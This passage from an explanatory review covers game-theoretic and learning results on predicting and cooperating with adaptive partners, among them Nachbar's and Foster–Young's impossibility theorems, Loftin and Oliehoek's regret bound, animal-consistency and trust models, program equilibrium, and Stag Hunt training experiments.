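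Suppose the first choices are heads and tails. Both players switch, so they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other play both heads and tails, so the coin is the only explanation left. Every choice against a coin has an average payoff of 0, so neither player has a reason to change, and they can go on mismatching in every round. Each player's forecast stays at 50%, however many identical moves it sees. Both wanted to coordinate and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but neither had considered that its partner might react to what it sees, as both players did.

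Adding reactive strategies to the list does not solve the problem. If a player believes that its partner remembers the last five rounds, the best reply requires a memory of more than five rounds, which puts it outside the set that the partner is likely to consider. Nachbar's general argument starts from any strategy that doesn't randomise. There is always a simple variant of that strategy that the partner could play to make the original choose the wrong action in every round. It would be odd for a belief to cover the original but leave out its simple variants. If the belief does cover the variant, the player could learn to predict the variant and would find that the original does badly against it, so the original was never a best reply to that belief. The argument also applies to strategies that randomise, because a random strategy is a best reply only if each of the fixed strategies it mixes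 is one too.

Nachbar calls a set of strategies neutral if it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the two players and their actions alike, and includes the trivial variants of its members. The set must also contain some strategies that don't randomise, and it must not shrink when a player gets more actions. The set of all strategies with a memory of a given length is neutral, and so is the set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out. Nachbar proves that no belief lets a player both predict every partner whose strategy is in a neutral set and find its own best reply within that set.

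The proof covers two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the partner does. The result holds in all of these games if the players are impatient enough. It holds for any degree of patience if a player who chooses the wrong action in every round gets less than it could have guaranteed itself. Matching Pennies (in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ), Rock-Paper-Scissors and several coordination games meet this condition.

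The theorem only partly covers the two basic games of cooperation. It does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is dominant in a single round. The Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, −5 and 2 has no dominant action, so the theorem applies to impatient hunters. It does not apply to patient ones, because a hunter who wrongly acts alone still gets 2, the payoff it could guarantee itself.

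Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, later proved a similar result for a large class of repeated games, and according to *Belief Learning* it also holds for players who settle for a strategy very close to the best. Nachbar claims only that theory cannot rule out a failure of prediction, not that prediction will fail in practice. Players with mistaken beliefs can still end up in equilibrium. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that its partner draws its actions from a fixed distribution, and plays a best reply to the frequencies it has seen so far. Both players are wrong about each other, yet *Belief Learning* reports that a slightly noisy version approaches equilibrium in every game where the players have common interests. The theorem shows that open-mindedness alone cannot guarantee that players will both predict and reply well. Players who can count on doing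 both must have started with expectations that already fitted together to some degree, as people who share a custom do.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether some unusual belief or cleverer learning rule might succeed. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that none can in one class of games. Their example is Matching Pennies played for treats. If both coins show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each treat.

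Suppose that A expects tails and so plays tails for certain. If B is a good forecaster, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player randomises and the other knows the odds. But a rational player randomises only when its two actions have equal expected value. If B puts the chance that A plays heads at 12.7%, for example, B's payoffs for the four outcomes must make its two actions equally good at exactly that figure. B can have only a limited number of forecasts after any history, but its payoffs can take any value in a continuous range. The probability that the two actions are equally good is therefore zero, so at least one player forecasts badly in every round.

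This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Players who look ahead might use conditional strategies that involve no randomness and are sometimes predictable, so the full proof is longer. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. They also show that the payoffs that make this rational also have probability zero.

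Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability. Each payoff includes a small, private random error, drawn once before play begins. The players are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and learn only from each other's moves. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts falls to zero, so occasional mistakes do not count as failure.

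The conflict with Kalai and Lehrer arises because the private payoffs vary continuously. No exact set of payoffs then has positive probability, and neither does the precise strategy that goes with it. If each player's payoffs came from a short list of known possibilities, the true ones would have positive probability, and beliefs could contain a grain of truth.

The result has little bearing on partners who want to cooperate. In a zero-sum game, players gain nothing from cooperating, and each does better if the other cannot predict it. But a hunter in a Stag Hunt gains by being predictable, and once it is confident in its partner it strictly prefers to hunt, so no exact balance is needed and a small change in payoffs makes no difference. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game if the errors are normally distributed, but the extended result holds only with some positive probability.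 Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so they can make any game resemble Matching Pennies. Small errors would hardly ever do this to a Stag Hunt.

### Learning to cooperate with an unknown adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, moved the problem closer to cooperation. They asked whether a learner, Alice, can find a good way to work with a partner, Bob, who adapts to her by an unknown rule. She is guaranteed that some simple behaviour would work well with him. In their first example, Alice receives these payoffs:

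| Alice's action | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob may be one of two grim-trigger players. The first plays action 1 as long as Alice does, but switches permanently to action 3 if she ever plays action 2. The second plays action 2 as long as Alice does, but switches permanently to action 3 if she ever plays action 1. Alice earns 2 per round if she always plays action 1 with the first Bob or always plays action 2 with the second.

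No strategy earns Alice 2 a round with both types of Bob, because she has to make her first move before she has seen anything. Bob's first move reveals his type, but if she has guessed wrong, he will play 3 from then on and she will get 1 a round. If she starts with action 1 with probability p, her expected average is 1 + p with the first Bob and 2 − p with the second. The lower of the two is greatest when p is one-half, so the most she can guarantee is an expected 1.5 a round.

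A partner who never forgives a first mistake is an extreme case, so Loftin and Oliehoek next consider partners who do forgive. They call Bob flexible if Alice can evaluate each of her options in a trial of limited length, whatever has happened before. Formally, each option has a long-run average payoff μ. If Alice uses the option for s rounds after any history, the expected gap between her average payoff and μ must be at most c/s^r, where c and r are constants and r > 1/4. Some existing learning algorithms do as well as the best fixed option against a flexible partner.

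Many ordinary learners, including fictitious play, are not flexible. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play in the game above and Alice has played action 1 for 100 rounds. If she switches to action 2, Bob keeps playing 1 until action 2 makes up more than half of her past actions. A trial of 50 rounds gives her a payoff of zero, although action 2 would eventually give her 2 per round forever. After 1,000 rounds of action 1, even a trial of 500 rounds would give her zero. The length of the trial she needs grows with the number of rounds already played, so no fixed c and r can satisfy the definition.

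In the Stag Hunt, this inertia leads to large losses. Suppose Alice has acted alone for 100 rounds and Bob hunts only once she has hunted in more than 70% of all rounds. She must hunt without him for 234 rounds before he joins her. She loses 7 points in each of those rounds compared with acting alone, or 1,638 in total. Each later round of joint hunting gains her only 3 points over acting alone, so she needs another 546 rounds to recover the loss. An agent that gives up before its partner joins will conclude that the partner is unwilling, when it is only slow to change its mind.

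Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. Bob is open-ended if each option has an expected long-run average payoff that Alice is guaranteed when she commits to it permanently, whatever she did earlier. The definition sets no limit on how long Bob may take to respond. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is fictitious play when both players have the same payoffs.

Their main theorem is that no learning algorithm does as well as the best fixed action against every open-ended partner. The proof uses a game with N actions, in which Alice gets 1 if she and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. It builds a Bob to suit each kind of Alice:

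- If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. He then starts to match one particular action, the one she was least likely to settle on, and stays random whenever she plays anything else. She will probably get 1/N a round for ever, while that action would have paid 1.
- If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and would match her only if she stayed longer. Any action would pay 1 if she kept to it, but she nearly always leaves too soon and sees only random play.

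An experimenter might respond by making her trials longer, but Bob knows her algorithm and lengthens his waiting time to match. He also makes his estimates stricter with each new trial, so the chance that she ever outlasts him stays small. Against algorithms that decide at random whether to settle, Loftin and Oliehoek use whichever of the two Bobs does more damage.

Regret is the gap between what the best fixed action would have earned and what Alice earns on average. For any algorithm and any N of at least 3, there is an open-ended Bob who makes her regret at least

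½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes, and not the continuation probability. With δ close to zero, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. These are large losses when the highest possible payoff is 1. The formula is also a simplification, and the inequality from which it comes gives about 0.08 and 0.36.

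The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It is a worst-case result that uses a different Bob for every algorithm, and it does not show how often a learner would meet such a partner. Bob has to know Alice's algorithm in full, though not how its random choices will turn out. The proof does not use Bob's own payoffs. If he also gained from matching, his random play in the ten-action game would earn him 0.1 a round when he could have had 1, so a self-interested partner would have reason to behave differently. Against algorithms that decide at random whether to settle, Bob's strategy may be impossible for a computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some practical algorithm could succeed against every partner that a computer can run.

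They propose replacing limits on Bob's speed with conditions on his reasons for adapting. Under the first condition, which they call computational rationality, Bob plays a best reply to his beliefs about Alice and chooses the simplest one if several do equally well. If he is sure that she will always play action 1, he won't use grim trigger, because always playing 1 gives him the same payoff and is simpler. If he thinks she is equally likely to play 1 or 2, adapting to her is worth the extra complexity.

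The second condition limits how deeply Bob reasons. Players at level 0 ignore their partner's behaviour, and players at each higher level adapt to those at the levels below. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest capping Bob's level, which would exclude a Bob whose behaviour makes no sense against any plausible Alice. They had not yet found a learning algorithm with guarantees under either condition.

A preference for simple strategies could also weaken cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if Bob is certain that Alice plays grim trigger, always cooperating earns him as much as a strategy that also threatens to punish her. He would choose always cooperating because it is simpler, and Alice could then exploit him. This problem does not arise in Loftin and Oliehoek's games because players have no temptation to defect.

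### Agents that also predict themselves

Part of the difficulty in all these results is that each player is predicting someone who is predicting it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that standard learning theory handles this badly because it treats an agent as separate from the world it predicts. They note that even learning-aware agents, which account for their influence on what a partner learns, often assume that the partner is not doing the same.

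An agent in this framework forms beliefs about "universes", each of which contains the agent, its partner and their surroundings. It predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. It can therefore use what it learns about itself to revise what it expects of others, on the principle that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. Earlier proposals for using similarity often required agents to read each other's code, but this framework does not.

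To predict well, such an agent must again have beliefs that contain a grain of truth, and now the truth includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues construct an idealised agent that meets this requirement. It considers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent relies on a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Nobody could run this agent as it stands, but it provides a standard for comparing real learners, and the idea has inspired a training method for practical agents.

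Self-prediction changes which choice is rational. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies of one agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent will defect if it considers only the effects of its choice, as it would against anyone. An agent that predicts itself also predicts that its copy will make the same choice, so it should expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperation is therefore rational for exact copies that predict themselves whenever mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

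Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about things the choice does not cause. The alternative, causal decision theory, recommends defecting even against a copy. The copies can cooperate without repeated play or the threat of retaliation, but their cooperation depends entirely on their similarity.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid reducing similarity to one number, but doing so gives a rough idea of how similar two agents must be for cooperation to be the better choice. Let s be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating earns 3s and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperation is better when s is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that overestimates s will cooperate with partners who defect, and get 0.

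Agents can be similar because they share an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or organisms with the same genes, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a task. The framework always leads agents to expect some similarity, because it favours simple universes and a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents. That expectation may be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state, not necessarily a cooperative one, in which each plays a best reply to its own beliefs about how its behaviour is linked to that of others.

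A record of matching behaviour is weak evidence that a partner is a close copy of the agent. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the partner may be a close copy or an unconditional cooperator. If the agent defected, a close copy would probably defect too, but an unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating and the agent would get a payoff of 5. The argument for cooperating therefore holds only if the partner is a close copy.

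## Models of what makes a partner dependable

Under the learning theorems, each player still needs a partner whose strategy it can predict. An agent can become easier to predict by behaving consistently, changing slowly, not calculating what it stands to gain, or letting others read its decision rule. Each of these can support cooperation but can also fail.

### Why animals that others watch become consistent

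Animals of the same species often have lasting differences in temperament. Some sticklebacks regularly attack intruders, for example, while others rarely do. Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing (2011), in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency*, ask why selection has not produced animals that adjust freely to each situation. They argue that consistency can benefit an animal by making it predictable, but only if some others respond to its past behaviour.

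An earlier manuscript by the same authors, *Variation, responsiveness and the evolution of behavioural consistency* (2009), works through the argument for the hawk-dove game. Two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, and doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. If the resource is worth 3 and losing a fight costs 10, the average payoffs are these:

| Own action | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
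|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3.5 | 3 |
| Dove | 0 | 1.5 |

The best reply to a hawk is to play dove, and vice versa, so neither action can take over. In simulations with these proportions, the population settled at 30% hawk. Most animals came to play hawk at random about 30% of the time, so their last move was almost no help in predicting their next one.

Mutation and drift still keep small differences between individuals, and an animal that watches others can profit from them. The model uses a rule from Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*. A responder plays dove against an animal that played hawk in its last contest, and hawk against one that played dove. Among unresponsive animals, the responder's gain per contest is

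δ × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance in the animals' individual probabilities of playing hawk. Here δ depends on the payoffs and equals 5 in this example; it is not the continuation probability. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gain is 0.05. Responders then spread if watching costs less than 0.05 per contest. If every animal had the same probability, watching would gain them nothing.

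Once there are responders, consistent animals do better than random ones. An animal that always plays hawk gets 3 against every responder, because the responder gives way, and one that always plays dove gets 0. An animal that plays hawk 30% of the time averages −0.15, because it often ends up fighting a responder that expected it to give way. Responders cannot take over, since they average only 0.25 against each other while a consistent hawk gets 3 against each of them. The population ends up with responders, consistent hawks and consistent doves. In a simulation of 5,000 animals, responders were kept out for the first 30,000 generations, and consistent animals replaced the random ones after responders appeared.

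The consistent hawk gains by being predictable, but its partner does not. The same is true in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are blocked by snow and each can dig or stay idle. Suppose a clear road is worth 4 to each driver and digging costs 2, or 1 each if they share the work. A responder digs if its partner was idle last time and stays idle if its partner dug. A driver who never digs gets 4 when paired with a responder, while one who always digs gets only 2. Wolf and his co-authors mention a similar case, in which a parent consistently puts little effort into raising its young and so forces its partner to do more.

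The responder's rule is the reverse of tit-for-tat because, in these games, the best reply to a selfish partner is to give way. The model does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, but its logic carries over to the Stag Hunt, where the result is better because being watched rewards an animal for hunting reliably. Suppose a responder hunts if its partner hunted last time and otherwise acts alone. With the earlier payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, a consistent hunter gets 5, a consistent loner gets 2, and an animal that hunts at random half the time averages 1.

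The evidence from real animals is thinner than the theory. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, urged researchers to start testing the models' assumptions and predictions. *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging* reports an advantage for consistent individuals, but also notes that fish shoals may change members too often for fish to learn each other's habits. If so, a fish's consistency could not influence how its partners behave.

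### When checking a partner is worth the cost

Watching a partner takes time and effort. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models the choice between checking and trusting blindly. One player decides whether to trust another. In one example, both get 0.3 if the first player refuses. If the first player trusts, both get 0.6 when the second cooperates, but when the second defects, it gets 1 and the first gets nothing. Without information about the second player, trust fails, because a trusted player gets more by defecting.

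Trusting is better than refusing if the partner cooperates more than 50% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the payoff from refusing. Suppose partners cooperate 50% of the time on average. If every partner cooperates at random half the time, past behaviour doesn't help predict the next decision, and a player who checks it gets 0.3 minus the cost of checking. If half the partners always cooperate and the other half never do, one past decision shows which kind a partner is, so the player can trust the first half and refuse the others, for an average of 0.45. Checking is then worth up to 0.15, although partners cooperate equally often on average in both cases.

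A partner benefits from defecting when players trust everyone. If players check its past behavior, it has a reason to cooperate, though not necessarily every time. When every player checks one past decision, a partner does best to cooperate 87.5% of the time. It is still accepted in most encounters, and its occasional defections raise its average payoff to about 0.606, compared with 0.6 for always cooperating.

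When players could check only one past decision, checking survived only if frequent mutation kept partners different. With two or more observations, these differences could last without frequent mutation. Checking remained worthwhile because some partners never cooperated and exploited players who trusted without checking, while others cooperated often enough to pass the checks.

In other cases, the population cycled. When most partners were trustworthy, players who trusted blindly did better than those who gave up some payoff to check, so blind trust spread. Untrustworthy partners then became more common, and players who refused everyone replaced the trusting ones. Trustworthiness eventually recovered, and the cycle began again. Selection removes the checkers in this model, whereas the similar decay of tit-for-tat populations begins with a chance loss of retaliators. Cycles and lasting mixtures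 of trustworthy and untrustworthy partners both became more common as the number of observations rose from two to four.

McNamara and colleagues assumed that players can always observe a partner's past decisions, regardless of how many others have trusted that partner. They acknowledge that in a real population this would probably depend on how many players trust without checking, since a partner whom nobody trusts has no way to build a good record.

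### Simple rules and few partners in an uncertain world

An agent may also be hard to predict because its behaviour depends on circumstances that its partner cannot see. *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics* (van den Berg and Wenseleers, 2018) simulates populations of 1,000 individuals who do not know exactly how cooperating will affect their own payoff. Each individual plays ten rounds with each of ten partners. Cooperating always gives the partner 2, but its effect on the cooperator varies between encounters, from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1. Individuals can either adjust their strategy to their estimate of this effect or use a heuristic, a single rule that ignores the estimate.

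When the estimates were accurate, about 10% of individuals evolved to use heuristics, and the population cooperated 46% of the time. When the estimates were poor, 83% used heuristics, and the population cooperated 87% of the time. The most common heuristic was a version of grim trigger, and a population that used it cooperated 90% of the time.

The individuals were uncertain about payoffs, and the model does not test whether they could predict each other. Still, the heuristic removes a source of unpredictability, because a partner who ignores its own estimate of what it would lose by cooperating responds only to what the two players have done. If it used the estimate, it might defect because it thought it would lose too much in that encounter.

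The extra cooperation is sometimes harmful. In a quarter of encounters, cooperating reduces an agent's own payoff by more than the 2 it adds to the partner's, so two cooperators do worse than two defectors. The heuristic cooperates anyway because it fits the average encounter, in which the reduction is 1. Van den Berg and Wenseleers found similar strategies and cooperation rates when the reduction was 1 in every encounter. A rule that fits the average encounter can work badly if the mix of encounters changes.

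When partners may die or be unavailable, selection can favour a few strong relationships over many weak ones, even though having more partners would seem to spread the risk. Aubier and Kokko (2022) found this in *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity of social relationships*. They simulated animals resembling vampire bats, which share food with others that have failed to find any. Each animal could make only a limited number of requests and donations at a time, so it had to choose between having more relationships and having stronger ones.

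More volatile conditions led to fewer, stronger relationships, whether the volatility came from random deaths, failed foraging, unavailable partners, or forgotten exchanges. A broad network protected older animals even in volatile conditions, but it took so long to build that many animals died before they could benefit from it. A few strong ties, by contrast, helped animals survive early in life.

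The model excludes cheating, so it shows why an animal might concentrate on a few willing partners but not how it could tell they were willing. Aubier and Kokko contrast the model with a study of macaques that formed more varied relationships after a hurricane. They suggest the macaques were adjusting to a single disaster, whereas the model describes evolution under constant volatility.

### How a slow partner can gain the larger share

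A partner that changes slowly is easier to learn about, because old observations of it stay accurate for longer. It may also gain more from cooperating. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that in mutualisms, relationships from which both species benefit, the slower-evolving species is likely to gain more than its share. For species in conflict, by contrast, evolving quickly is an advantage, according to the Red Queen hypothesis.

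A small bargaining game shows how this can happen. Suppose members of two species meet in pairs to divide a benefit of 6, and each individual is either modest or greedy:

| Own type | Partner is modest | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3 | 2 |
| Greedy | 4 | 0 |

Greedy members of one species get more than modest ones as long as less than one-third of the other species is greedy. In both stable outcomes, one species is entirely greedy and gets 4, while the other is entirely modest and gets 2.

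Suppose that 60% of each species is greedy at first. Greedy individuals average 1.6 and modest ones 2.4, so modesty spreads in both species. When the greedy share has fallen to 20% in the fast species, it may still be 55% in the slow one. Greedy individuals in the slow species then average 3.2 and modest ones 2.8, so greed starts to spread there. In the fast species, greedy individuals still average only 1.8 and modest ones 2.45, so greed disappears. Members of the slow species end up with 4 each, and members of the fast species with 2.

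Bergstrom and Lachmann explain this advantage as a form of commitment. A slowly evolving species cannot change its strategy quickly, so the other species has to adapt to it. They also find that population structure increases the slower species' advantage.

Evolving faster can be an advantage from other starting points. If only 10% of each species is greedy, greed spreads in both. The fast species passes the one-third mark first, so greed stops being an advantage in the slow species, which ends up modest. Whether speed helps therefore depends on the starting shares and the payoffs. With the payoffs above, if one species evolves far faster than the other and every combination of starting shares is equally likely, the slow species wins in two-thirds of cases.

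The result can reverse when individuals interact with several partners at once. Suppose each individual deals with two members of the other species. A greedy individual gets 4 unless both partners are greedy, in which case it gets 0. A modest one gets 3 if both partners are modest and 2 otherwise. A greedy individual then does better than a modest one until about 69% of the other species is greedy, and the slow species wins in only about 31% of cases. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, showed more generally that games with several players can favour fast evolution even where two-player games favour slow evolution.

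Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards, unequal payoffs and unequal numbers of partners can each shift the advantage from the slower-evolving species to the faster-evolving one, or the reverse. Real mutualisms often have these features. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* suggests that the Red King hypothesis may need changing for corals, because each colony houses many algal cells.

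Slowness gives an agent bargaining power only if its partner does better by giving way than by resisting. In the bargaining game, the best reply to a greedy partner is to be modest. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator that is slow to learn it is being exploited only loses more. A slow partner may also be slow to start cooperating, as Bob was in the Stag Hunt with Alice. Differences in speed can also affect which of two learning programs adapts to the other.

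### Cooperating without looking at the temptation

Even a partner with a long record of cooperation may defect when it has enough to gain. People often put more trust in someone who helps without first working out what they would give up. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game.

In each round, an envelope contains the size of player 1's temptation to defect, which is usually low but occasionally high. Player 1 can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees whether player 1 looked and whether player 1 cooperated, and then decides whether to continue the relationship. If player 2 ends it, both get nothing from then on.

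Suppose that the temptation is low with probability q and that a relationship player 2 wants to continue has another round with probability δ. Cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of a and player 2 a payoff of b. Defection gives player 1 either c_l or c_h, depending on whether the temptation is low or high, and gives player 2 a negative payoff, d. Three conditions matter:

- a / (1 − δ) < c_h, so the high temptation is worth more to player 1 than the whole relationship.
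- qb + (1 − q)d < 0, so player 2 does better to leave than to stay with someone who defects whenever the temptation is high.
- a / (1 − δ) ≥ qc_l + (1 − q)c_h, so player 1 prefers a lasting relationship to defecting once without knowing the temptation.

For example, let δ be 0.9 and let cooperation give each player 1 per round. The relationship is then worth 10 to player 1. The temptation to defect is worth 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 15 in the other, and player 2 loses 20 if player 1 defects. If player 1 looks at the temptation before choosing, it will cooperate when the temptation is low and defect when it is high. Player 2's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round, so it should leave.

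If player 2 tolerated looking and left only after a defection, player 1 could expect a total of about 12.6 by looking, compared with 10 by cooperating without looking. Looking helps player 1 by showing when to defect, which is why player 2 should not accept it. If player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks, looking and then defecting earns player 1 only 3.3 on average. Player 1 then does best to keep the envelope closed and cooperate, and player 2 does best to stay. Hoffman and his co-authors found that this behaviour also emerges when populations learn or evolve.

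In the envelope game, player 1's next move is predictable when player 1 doesn't look at the temptation, even though the temptation varies. Player 1 could find out the exact temptation but chooses not to because player 2 is watching. The heuristics in van den Berg and Wenseleers's simulations also ignored the cost of cooperation, but they spread because estimates of that cost were unreliable.

The arrangement breaks down if player 2 cannot see whether player 1 has looked, since player 1 could then look secretly and defect when the temptation is high. It also breaks down if the high temptation is above 82 in this example, because player 1 would then do better to defect without looking. If the high temptation were only 8, looking would do no harm, because player 1 would still rather keep the relationship than defect. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is only one possible outcome.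 If player 2 always leaves, player 1 has no reason to cooperate, and if player 1 always defects, player 2 has no reason to stay.

### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs can be more transparent to each other than people can, because one program can take another's code as input. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied this in *Program Equilibrium*, where each player chooses a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. The programs play only once, but a program's move can still depend on what the other program would do.

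One such program compares its own code with the other player's, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Players can cooperate in a single round because each has committed to a program that the other can check.

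This method is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs defect against each other, even though they otherwise work the same way. Programmers working independently would have to agree on every character in advance.

A natural alternative is to simulate the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) solves this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move.

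When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Each earlier run in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain involves 20 program runs on average. The two programs can have completely different code, since only their behaviour matters.

The program works like tit-for-tat, but it responds to the partner's simulated move instead of the partner's previous move. A program that always defects against it gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, whereas one that always cooperates gets 3. In this game, always cooperating is the best reply as long as ε is at most one-third. The chain of simulations then continues with a probability of at least two-thirds, the same minimum that tit-for-tat needs in the repeated game.

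In an evolving population, unconditional cooperators could spread by drift among users of Oesterheld's program, as they could among users of tit-for-tat. The program also cannot finish if the one it is simulating runs forever for some other reason, and it relies on the other player using the code they have shown. If the other program keeps learning after its code has been read, the simulation may predict its old behavior.

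Transparency can also be one-sided. *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (Loewith, 2025) proposes that how well two parties can predict each other helps determine what kind of relationship they form, how stable it is and how power is divided between them. Loewith argues that people have generally been able to predict the animals, plants and tools they coevolved with better than these could predict people, and that AI may be the first exception. The paper develops this hypothesis by classifying degrees of prediction and mapping past, present and possible future relationships.

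The simple games support the idea that prediction affects power, but the better predictor does not always have the advantage. In Matching Pennies, a player who can foresee the other's choice wins every time. In the bargaining game with modest and greedy players, foresight can be a handicap. A player who knows that its partner can foresee its demand can safely be greedy. The partner then does best to be modest, and gets 2 while the more predictable player gets 4.

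## Training experiments in which learners lose cooperation

Learning alone can cause two agents to stop cooperating, even when neither would gain by stopping. Training experiments show this most clearly with learners whose only information about their partner is the reward they receive each round.

### How a failed hunt becomes a reason to stop

In one common method, policy-gradient learning, the learner stores a number θ for its inclination to hunt, and hunts with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). After each round it compares its payoff with its recent average, b, and changes θ by

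η × (payoff − b) × (1 − p) after hunting, or −η × (payoff − b) × p after acting alone

where η is the learning rate.

In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, a learner averages 2.8 when it and its partner each hunt 80% of the time. With a learning rate of 1, a successful hunt raises θ by 0.44 and a failed one lowers it by 1.56, so one failure outweighs three successes. A single failure cuts the learner's hunting rate from 80% to 46%, compared with 77% at a learning rate of 0.1. The learner gets −5 from a failed hunt whether or not the partner was exploring, which means trying an action to see its payoff.

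Averaged over many rounds to remove luck, the change in θ is η × p(1 − p) × (10q − 7), where q is the partner's hunting rate. The table shows five such updates for one learner, with a learning rate of 1 and a starting hunting rate of 80%. Its partner explores by choosing at random in a growing share of rounds, and hunts in all the others.

| Rounds in which the partner chooses at random | Partner's hunting rate | Average payoff from hunting | Learner's hunting rate after the update |
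|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 4 | 85% |
| 40% | 80% | 3 | 86% |
| 60% | 70% | 2 | 86% |
| 80% | 60% | 1 | 85% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 81% |

The updates make a learner hunt more often if its partner hunts more than 70% of the time, and less often if its partner hunts less than that. If the partner stays at 50%, two more updates bring the learner down to 69%, which gives a partner that is also learning a reason to hunt less.

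When both learners explore, it takes less exploration to make them hunt less. If two learners are each inclined to hunt 80% of the time but choose at random in 40% of rounds, they actually hunt 68% of the time. Hunting then pays 1.8 on average, less than the 2 from not hunting, so both learn to hunt less. If they explored in only 20% of rounds, they would hunt 74% of the time and learn to hunt more.

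### Selfish and prosocial learners in Stag Hunts

In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners in a Stag Hunt that rewarded joint hunting with 2 and acting alone with 1. They varied the loss from hunting without a partner. Selfish pairs did badly when that loss was large, because a larger loss means an agent's partner must be more likely to hunt for hunting to be worthwhile.

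Their remedy was to make a learner prosocial, meaning that it maximises

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

In the 5, −5, 2 game, giving the partner's payoff a weight of α and the learner's own a weight of 1 − α lowers the cooperation threshold from 0.70 to 0.70 × (1 − α). A learner that weighs both payoffs equally (α = 0.5) hunts if its partner is at least 35% likely to hunt. The threshold falls because the learner's objective now includes what its partner loses by hunting alone.

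Making one of the two learners prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, so a designer who cares only about one agent's payoff may still want that agent to value its partner's payoff. Fairness-minded learners displaced selfish ones in evolutionary models for a similar reason.

Making agents prosocial helped less in larger groups. In a network of five where everyone played with one central agent, making that agent prosocial helped a great deal, but one prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with each other. In another five-player game, the lowest contribution determined everyone's benefit, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

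Agents can also have trouble learning to hunt together. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a grid version of the stag hunt in which the stag chases the nearer agent. An agent exploring at random usually met the stag alone, lost points and learned to avoid it, so making just one learner prosocial made little difference. They warn that a prosocial agent can be exploited in a social dilemma, and that selfishness is better when the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt.

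### Keeping cooperation once it exists

*The Price of Paranoia* (April 2026) starts with learners that already cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues say that a learner retains cooperation if its hunting rate stays at or above the threshold throughout a given period. They argue that optimistic methods, which discount bad results early in training, are good at helping learners find cooperation, but that these learners easily lose it when a partner's behaviour varies.

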